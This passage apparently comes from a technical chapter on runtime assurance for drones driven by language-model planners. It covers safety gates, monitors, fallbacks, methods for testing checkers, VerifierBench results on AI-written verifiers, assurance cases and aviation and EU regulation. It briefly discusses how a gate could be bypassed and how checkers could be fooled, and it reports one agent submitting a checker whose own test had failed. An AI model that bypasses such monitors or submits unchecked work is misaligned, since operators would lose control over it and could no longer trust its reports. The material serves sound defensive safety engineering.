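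A shared mistake of this kind contributed to a fuel emergency in February 2005 on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The active fuel computer had issued the right pumping commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, and the aircraft's logic still classed the active one as healthy. The same faulty definition of "healthy" had disabled both the fuel control and its backup warning.

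### Unnecessary interventions

A checker can reduce unsafe actions only by intervening, and some of its interventions will be mistakes. Littlewood and Rushby count unnecessary interventions separately from missed dangers because the two have different causes and consequences. The total risk is the rate of missed dangers multiplied by the harm each one causes, plus the rate of unnecessary interventions multiplied by the harm each one causes.

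In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data caused by a failed connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the displays. The monitor worked as specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have prevented the blackout.

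An unnecessary return to base usually delays the drone by a few minutes. If the drone is delivering urgent medicine, that delay could matter more than landing with 19 units instead of 20. Engineers should therefore consider the harm an intervention could cause when they set the threshold.

### Sampling, searching and checking every case

Test teams can choose scenarios in several ways. If each flight on the repaired plan's first trip, to A and B, uses *k* times the predicted energy, the drone lands with 96 − 50*k* units and breaks the battery rule when *k* is above 1.52. This example assumes that *k* is between 0.8 and 1.6.

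**Sampling** picks values at random. If every value in the range is equally likely, 10% of the samples break the rule, and ten samples miss the problem 35% of the time. If the range ended at 1.521, only about one sample in 720 would break the rule, and even 1,000 samples would miss it 25% of the time.

**Active search** uses each result to choose the next scenario. At a *k* of 1.0, the drone lands 26 units above the limit. The margin falls to 16 at 1.2 and 6 at 1.4, so the search keeps increasing *k* until the drone breaks the rule. Schmidt and Pretschner's tool, StellaUAV, uses optimization algorithms in this way to generate difficult test cases for drones. Search works less well when the margin doesn't shrink as the scenarios get closer to a failure. If the drone fails only when a corridor closes during one particular minute, the margin may be the same for every other minute.

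**Exhaustive checking** treats *k* as an unknown in a formula. An *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, receives the following question:

Is there a *k* with 0.8 ≤ *k* ≤ 1.6 and 96 − 50*k* < 20?

The solver returns yes with an example, such as 1.6. If the upper limit is 1.5, it returns no, and that result covers all of the infinitely many values in the range.

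*Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to whole drone missions. The model describes three-dimensional movement in steps, battery use, obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits. The positions of the obstacles and zones are unknown but stay within set bounds. The solver searches for an arrangement in which a fixed mission policy breaks a requirement or can no longer recover safely. If it finds one, it returns the arrangement and the flight that fails. Otherwise, the policy is correct for every arrangement the bounds allow.

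| Method | If it finds no failure | Can it estimate the failure rate in service? |
|---|---|---|
| Representative sampling | The failure rate is probably below about 3/*n* | Yes |
| Active search | The search didn't find one, but one may exist | No |
| Exhaustive checking | None exists in the model within the stated bounds | No |

A check that allows three obstacles doesn't cover a fourth, and a moving obstacle needs a different model. Ul Ain and colleagues check one fixed policy, but a language model may write a new plan for every request. An engineer would then have to repeat the check for each plan or check the gate and fallback instead.

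Engineers shouldn't mix the results of these methods. A search targets scenarios where the drone is likely to fail, so 50 failures in 100 scenarios don't mean that half of all missions will fail. The team can still use those 50 scenarios to correct the action model, adjust a monitor's threshold, and retest every later version.

### Testing the checks themselves

A gate or monitor needs tests in which it should step in and tests in which it should not. For the drone, these could include:

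| Test | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Submit the loop base–A–B–C–base | Refuse, because it lands with 14 units |
| Submit three separate trips, in the order C, B, A | Accept, although the planner normally starts with A |
| Submit a route from B to base through A while the direct corridor is closed | Accept if enough battery remains |
| Freeze the gauge at 100 after take-off | Raise an alarm at the end of the first leg |
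| Add ten units to every gauge reading | Raise an alarm |
| Hold back battery readings for two minutes | Treat the old reading as out of date |

The fifth test would fail because the consumption monitor described earlier checks only the difference between readings. By deliberately causing a fault, a method called *fault injection*, testers can find this gap before a faulty gauge exposes it in service.

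The delay test can also reveal an error that never appears on a fast test network. In the earlier example, the monitor raised the alarm at B when the reading fell to 41 units, a threshold that allowed for two minutes of delay at three units a minute. If readings arrive another two minutes late, the drone may have only 29 units when it starts for home, and it will land with 14.

Fault injection shows how the system responds to a fault but doesn't measure how often the fault will occur. The zero-failure calculation applies here too, so a monitor that detects all of 100 representative injected faults could still miss up to about 3% of such faults.

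Engineers can also use *mutation testing* to check whether the tests are demanding enough. They remove or change one condition in the checker's code, such as the battery check, and run the tests again. If every verdict stays the same, the tests don't cover that condition. Engineers can also run the tests on a checker that accepts every plan, which should fail the tests with violations, and on one that rejects every plan, which should fail the tests with valid plans.

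### VerifierBench: when agents write the checks

Testing with valid plans becomes more important when a language model writes the checker. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 222 tasks involving tool calls, changes to a simulated environment and software repairs. For each task, the agent had to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. The benchmark then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden cases, including unusual but valid solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

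All 19 models wrote checkers that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% |

The high rejection rates are partly misleading, because a checker that rejects every solution to its task stops every attack but is useless. In the records the researchers analysed, which came from nine of the models, such checkers made between 87.9% and 96.0% of the wrong rejections.

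In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted tools, but left out a harmless query that looks up a customer's past disputes. The instructions allowed this query, and the checker rejected all nine valid solutions that used it. The agent's own tests didn't reveal the mistake because its example solution didn't use the query either. The example failed for a different reason, but the agent submitted the checker anyway. In a retail task, a checker identified office items by keywords that didn't include "headphones", so it found only two of the three items and rejected every valid solution.

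Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each condition in a checker to a requirement, then testing the condition with a solution that differs in a permitted way. For the drone, a checker might require every plan to start with A because every example did. A valid plan that starts with C would expose this error, but more examples that start with A would not.

The VerifierBench checkers judge finished work, so the percentages don't measure how often a gate would wrongly refuse an action. Each model wrote its checkers only once per setup, and the researchers chose the detailed examples to explain failures. But human-written checkers had problems too. The team excluded 45 of its original 267 tasks because of faults in the source material, including 35 in which a program counted skipped tests as passes.

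### Which results to report

A single score can hide most of what matters about a safety system. An evaluation should report at least five measures together:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Safe completion | Missions that reach the goal and break no rule, as a share of all missions attempted |
| Violations | Missions that break at least one rule, including those that don't reach the goal |
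| Wrong refusals | Permitted proposals that the gate refuses, as a share of all permitted proposals |
| Intervention rate | Refusals, corrections and switches to the fallback per mission, with unnecessary ones listed separately |
| Delay | Time the checks add to normal operation, and time from a hazard to the response |

Suppose that, per 1,000 missions, a new gate reduces violations from 40 to 2 but also reduces safe completions from 900 to 600. An operator needs both figures to decide whether to use the gate, because either one alone would be misleading. The study of airline and retail agents described earlier found a similar problem, where a verifier blocked many unsafe actions but few tasks ended both safely and successfully.

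The wrong refusals can help explain the lost completions. If the gate refused many safe flights, a more accurate gauge or a less cautious model might recover some of them. If it refused only unsafe flights, the planner needs to improve. The team can tell these cases apart by replaying each refused proposal in simulation, although the reliability of the result depends on the simulator's accuracy.

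The report should also include the longest delays, not just the average, and what the system did while it waited. A gate that usually answers in 0.1 seconds but takes 30 seconds on one plan in 1,000 has an average delay of about 0.13 seconds, and the slow answer may come just when the drone is hovering at C and needs a new route home.

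## Building the case for certification

Certification is a decision by a regulator or an independent assessor that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. A drone might be safe enough to photograph farmland but too dangerous over a crowded beach, even though its plans would pass the same validator in both places. A proof about one plan is useful evidence, but the assessor has to judge every mission the drone will fly, including those nobody has planned yet.

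Engineers present their evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its stated use. They divide the main claim into smaller claims and give evidence for each. A good case also includes any remaining doubts.

### An assurance case for the drone

The top claim could be "The drone can photograph A, B and C from this base without unacceptable risk to people or other aircraft." The claim applies only under these operating conditions:

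- Each flight uses at most 1.5 times the energy in the action model, and each photo uses 2 units.
- The battery holds 100 units after a recharge.
- No corridor closes while the drone is away from base.
- No crowds gather under the corridors.

The next table gives the supporting claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules:** a mission that follows the rules is acceptably safe | Example runs, clause-by-clause coverage, a review by pilots | A danger that no rule mentions |
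| **Energy:** flights stay within 1.5 times the predicted use | Test flights in different winds and temperatures | Weather that the tests did not include |
| **Gate:** it admits only actions that leave a safe way home | A proof of the decision rule, tests of the code, attempts to bypass it | A forgotten route to the motors |
| **Monitor:** it detects excess energy use and late readings in time | Fault injection, measured delays | Faults that affect every reading equally |
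| **Fallback:** it gets the drone home from any state the gate allows | The energy calculation, test flights home from each site | A motor failure on the way |
| **Sensors:** the gauge is off by at most five units | Laboratory measurements, comparison with battery voltage | Ageing and cold |

The table leaves out the planner because the safety argument should hold however bad its plans are. Checking each plan before take-off still helps the drone complete its missions and avoid unnecessary returns.

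The weakest claims limit confidence in the whole case. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that each claim is false at 4% for the rules, 3% for energy, 0.5% for the gate, 1% for the monitor, 2% for the fallback and 3% for the sensors. The chance that at least one is false could be as high as 13.5%. Removing all doubt about the gate would lower this only to 13%, while halving the doubt about the rules would lower it to 11.5%. A team that has proved its gate correct should therefore spend its next month on the rules or the sensors.

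### What runtime assurance changes

Aviation engineers traditionally build confidence in each component before an aircraft flies, which they call design-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269, describes runtime assurance as an alternative or an addition to this. It applies the Simplex idea to aircraft, mainly drones, and divides the system into five parts:

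| Part in F3269 | What it does | In the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job without the usual safety evidence | The planner and executor |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the other safety parts use it | Compares the gauge with voltage and expected energy use |
| Safety monitor | Decides which part should be in control | The gate and the runtime monitor |
| Switch | Passes on the commands of the selected part | The link to the motor controller |
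| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | Flies straight home |

Only the complex function is allowed to lack the usual evidence. The other four parts must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment assigns to them, so most of the safety burden moves from the planner to those parts.

The standard also distinguishes the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. The drone's limit is 20 units. Its threshold is higher and depends on its position, for example 42.5 units at A or B. Under ASTM's definitions, a landing with 19 units is a failure of the runtime assurance system, even if the planner caused it.

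*Coverage* is the set of conditions in which both the monitor and the recovery function work. The drone's monitor can detect that a flight has used twice the predicted energy, but the evidence that the fallback works only goes up to 1.5 times, so this flight is outside the coverage. The alarm will still sound, and flying home may still be the best option, but the case no longer supports the claim that the drone will arrive safely.

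A human, such as a remote pilot who takes over after an alarm, can serve as the recovery function. The certification case must then include evidence that the pilot will notice the alarm, understand it and respond in time.

### Which changes reopen the case

The main commercial advantage of this architecture is that a developer can replace the planner without repeating the whole certification argument. This works only if the gate meets the conditions that Wan and colleagues set for independence from the planner, such as having no bypass. The 2021 revision of the ASTM standard similarly allows upgrades to the unassured function after certification, but it aims only to minimize the resulting changes to the approval and doesn't guarantee that there will be none.

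| Change | Effect on the drone's case |
|---|---|
| A new language model with the same actions and access | The safety claims stand, but the team repeats the bypass and integration tests and measures mission success again |
| A new action, such as landing at C to wait | Reopens the rules, the action model, the gate and the fallback, which now has to be able to take off |
| A gauge with an error of up to eight units | Reopens the sensor claim and raises the reading needed at A, before continuing to B, from 79.5 to 82.5 |
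| A heavier camera that raises the energy limit to 1.7 times the prediction | Reopens the energy claim and raises the charge needed at A, before continuing to B, from 74.5 to 81.5 |
| A new site | Adds legs to the model and requires a new review of what lies beneath them |
| More frequent use of the fallback | Reopens the fallback claim, even if nobody has changed any equipment |

Even the change in the first row can require reassessing the energy claim if the new planner sends the aircraft into windier conditions than the test flights covered.

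To keep track of such links, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends versioning interface specifications and updating them along with the model, its training data, the operating conditions and the evidence from use. For the drone, the record could show that gate version 7 assumes gauge type B and an energy limit of 1.5. Anyone who changes the gauge can then find the claims that depend on it.

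### Laws and standards

A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but regulators often accept compliance with a standard as evidence that a product meets the law. A company that uses another method has to convince the regulator that the method is just as good.

Most airborne software follows DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard that aviation regulators accept. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At the stricter levels, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it. A supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs if they justify the method and its assumptions. The drone's developer could use DO-333 for the gate. It is much less useful for the language model, which has no lines of code that implement "avoid closed corridors".

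This mismatch is one reason the industry is writing a new standard. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* examined why existing standards cannot reliably support the certification of machine learning. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are preparing the new standard together, as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE has since listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

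The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also preparing rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

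The November proposal covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. A drone that flies its missions with little or no human involvement would probably belong to EASA's next level, "advanced automation". EASA's draft guidance of June 2026 addresses that level, along with reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Until final rules exist, EASA can set special conditions for individual products, and it had already used its earlier guidance to do so before publishing its 2023 roadmap.

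EASA (2026) says the amount of evidence should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the AI system. Its example resembles the planner and the gate. An AI tool may not need its own qualification if an aviation organization fully and independently verifies the tool's output, but it does need qualification if the organization relies on unverified output for safety-related work.

A small survey drone in the EU would more likely need an operating authorization based on a risk assessment than a full certificate. The same assurance case could support either.

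Four voluntary standards deal with different parts of road vehicle safety. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake computer that crashes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera works as designed but doesn't recognize a pedestrian in an unusual costume. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI components. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product but doesn't prescribe a design or set pass/fail criteria for safety.

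UN vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without continuous supervision by the driver. UN negotiators have also drawn up a broader regulation on automated driving, which includes a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in service. The United States doesn't use the UN approval system, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

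The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding law and will apply from 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). According to a European Parliament summary, six categories of product need an independent assessment, including safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning and machinery with such systems built in. A warehouse robot whose learned vision system stops it when a person comes near might fall into these categories. If a simple light barrier stops the robot and the learned system only chooses which box to move next, the case for independent assessment on this ground is much weaker.

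The EU's AI Act is also binding, but the EU has postponed many of its requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sets two new dates for high-risk systems:

- **2 December 2027** for listed uses, such as AI that assesses job applicants or a person's creditworthiness
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws

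The requirements include risk management, good data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and robustness. None of them requires a formal proof. A customer-service agent that issues refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

Most of these requirements don't apply directly to drones, cars or machinery. The AI Act leaves such products mainly to the laws of their own sectors, and the 2026 amendments moved machinery into this group. The European Commission must now add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It must also take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

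The European Union also revised its definition of a safety component, which now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property and components whose failure would endanger them. The drone's planner doesn't have a safety purpose, so its status depends on whether its failure is dangerous. A manufacturer could argue that the gate and fallback make such a failure harmless, but it is unclear whether authorities will accept this argument.

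Legal tests for changes to a system can differ from engineering ones. If a high-risk system was on the market before its compliance date, a later "significant" change to its design brings it fully under the AI Act's high-risk rules. A new planner might count as a significant change even if the engineers' safety argument stays the same.

Several of these instruments address checks during operation:

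| Instrument | Legal force | Checks during operation |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-333 | Voluntary, accepted by regulators | A suitable independent monitor can lower the level required of the software it watches |
| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary | The main subject of the standard |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Voluntary, still a draft | Not final |
| EASA's AI rules | Proposed, not yet in force | Performance monitoring, with attention to human override and recovery |
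| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Fault detection and a move to a safe state |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Monitoring in the field and safety measures during use |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding where a country applies it | A request for the driver to take over, then an automatic minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond |
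| Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Self-evolving control systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space |
| AI Act | Binding, with phased dates | Logs and human oversight, with fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness |

Only F3269 sets out a complete architecture for using an unverified component alongside a monitor and a fallback. None of the binding laws in the table requires a temporal-logic monitor or a verified plan validator, so developers have to show how these tools help meet the laws' more general requirements.

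### Should regulators rely on runtime assurance?

Supporters of runtime assurance say the alternatives are worse. Nobody can yet verify a language-model planner, and Wan and colleagues argue that learned components change too quickly for regulators to recertify the whole system each time. A fixed gate and a simple fallback are small enough for a regulator to examine.

The approach also has a precedent in ground-collision avoidance, which F3269 uses as an example and Auto GCAS already performs on fighter jets. The monitor only has to detect when the aircraft is running out of room to pull up, which it can do without predicting what the pilot will do or understanding why.

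Institutions have shown some interest too. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who explained the revision of F3269, included people from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, though this doesn't amount to regulatory approval. When ASTM published the revision, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions, and the standard contains only an expectation that it will help regulators accept them.

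The main objection to runtime assurance is that it can make a system look better verified than it is, because the system's safety still depends on perception, the fallback and the rules. In the earlier example, the battery gauge always reads ten units too high, so the drone can break the battery rule even if the gate's code has no bugs.

A voltage measurement can catch that error, but perception is a much bigger problem for a kitchen robot that must not touch a child. Its monitor must locate the child, and the only practical detector may be another neural network. Safety then depends largely on a learned component again, this time inside the monitor. Consistency checks don't help much if the detector misses the child, because there may be no second observation to compare with. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that perception software report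 "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high, but a detector can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

Finding a safe fallback and writing the rules can be just as hard. The drone can fly home, but a robot carrying a pan of hot oil may have no action that is safe in every situation. For a software agent that writes medical advice, nobody can write a short formula for "harmless".

The objection is therefore strong for the kitchen robot and the medical agent, and weaker for the drone. Regulators have good reason to accept runtime assurance where engineers can measure the danger reliably and have a tested response to it. Where the monitor depends on a neural network, that network needs the same scrutiny as any other safety-critical part, so the architecture saves much less work.

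### Using operating records

An approval rests on predictions about how the system will behave in service, and the monitors produce the data to test them. UL 4600 uses *safety performance indicators* for this purpose. Each one is a measurement linked to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold that shows when the claim is in trouble. For the drone, they could include:

| Claim | What to record | What reopens the claim |
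|---|---|---|
| Flights use at most 1.5 times the predicted energy | The ratio for every leg | A leg above 1.5, or a steady rise towards it |
| The gauge is off by at most five units | A laboratory measurement at each service | A larger error |
| Nothing bypasses the gate | Every motor command, matched with the gate's approvals | A command without an approval |
| The fallback takes over on at most 1 mission in 100 | Every switch and its cause | A rate clearly above the limit |
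| The rules cover the important dangers | Complaints, near misses and accidents | A dangerous event that broke no rule |

Some results are ambiguous because of chance. Suppose the operator installs a new planner and the fallback takes over on 12 of the next 500 missions. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the expected number of takeovers would be five, and the probability of 12 or more would be only about 0.5%. The operator should reopen the fallback claim even if the drone returned safely all 12 times.

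The records should include the versions of the planner, gate, monitor and rules for each mission, or the team won't be able to tell which change caused a problem. They should also include refusals, so that the team can replay them in simulation.

The table includes a laboratory measurement because monitor logs can't show failures that the monitor misses, such as a constant gauge error. Similarly, reports from people on the ground can reveal problems that the rules don't cover, such as a drone that frightens horses on every flight while its log shows that it followed all four rules.

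The AI Act legally requires parts of this process for high-risk systems. Providers must keep logs, monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The requirements the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation must also reflect these duties.

When a record contradicts a claim, the operator can sometimes fly the drone before the team has rebuilt the whole case. If energy use exceeds the limit only in strong wind, a lower wind limit may be enough while engineers collect more data. If the fallback rate rose after a planner update, the operator can go back to the previous version. An unexplained motor command is more serious because it suggests that something can bypass the gate. The drone should then stay on the ground until the team finds out what sent the command.
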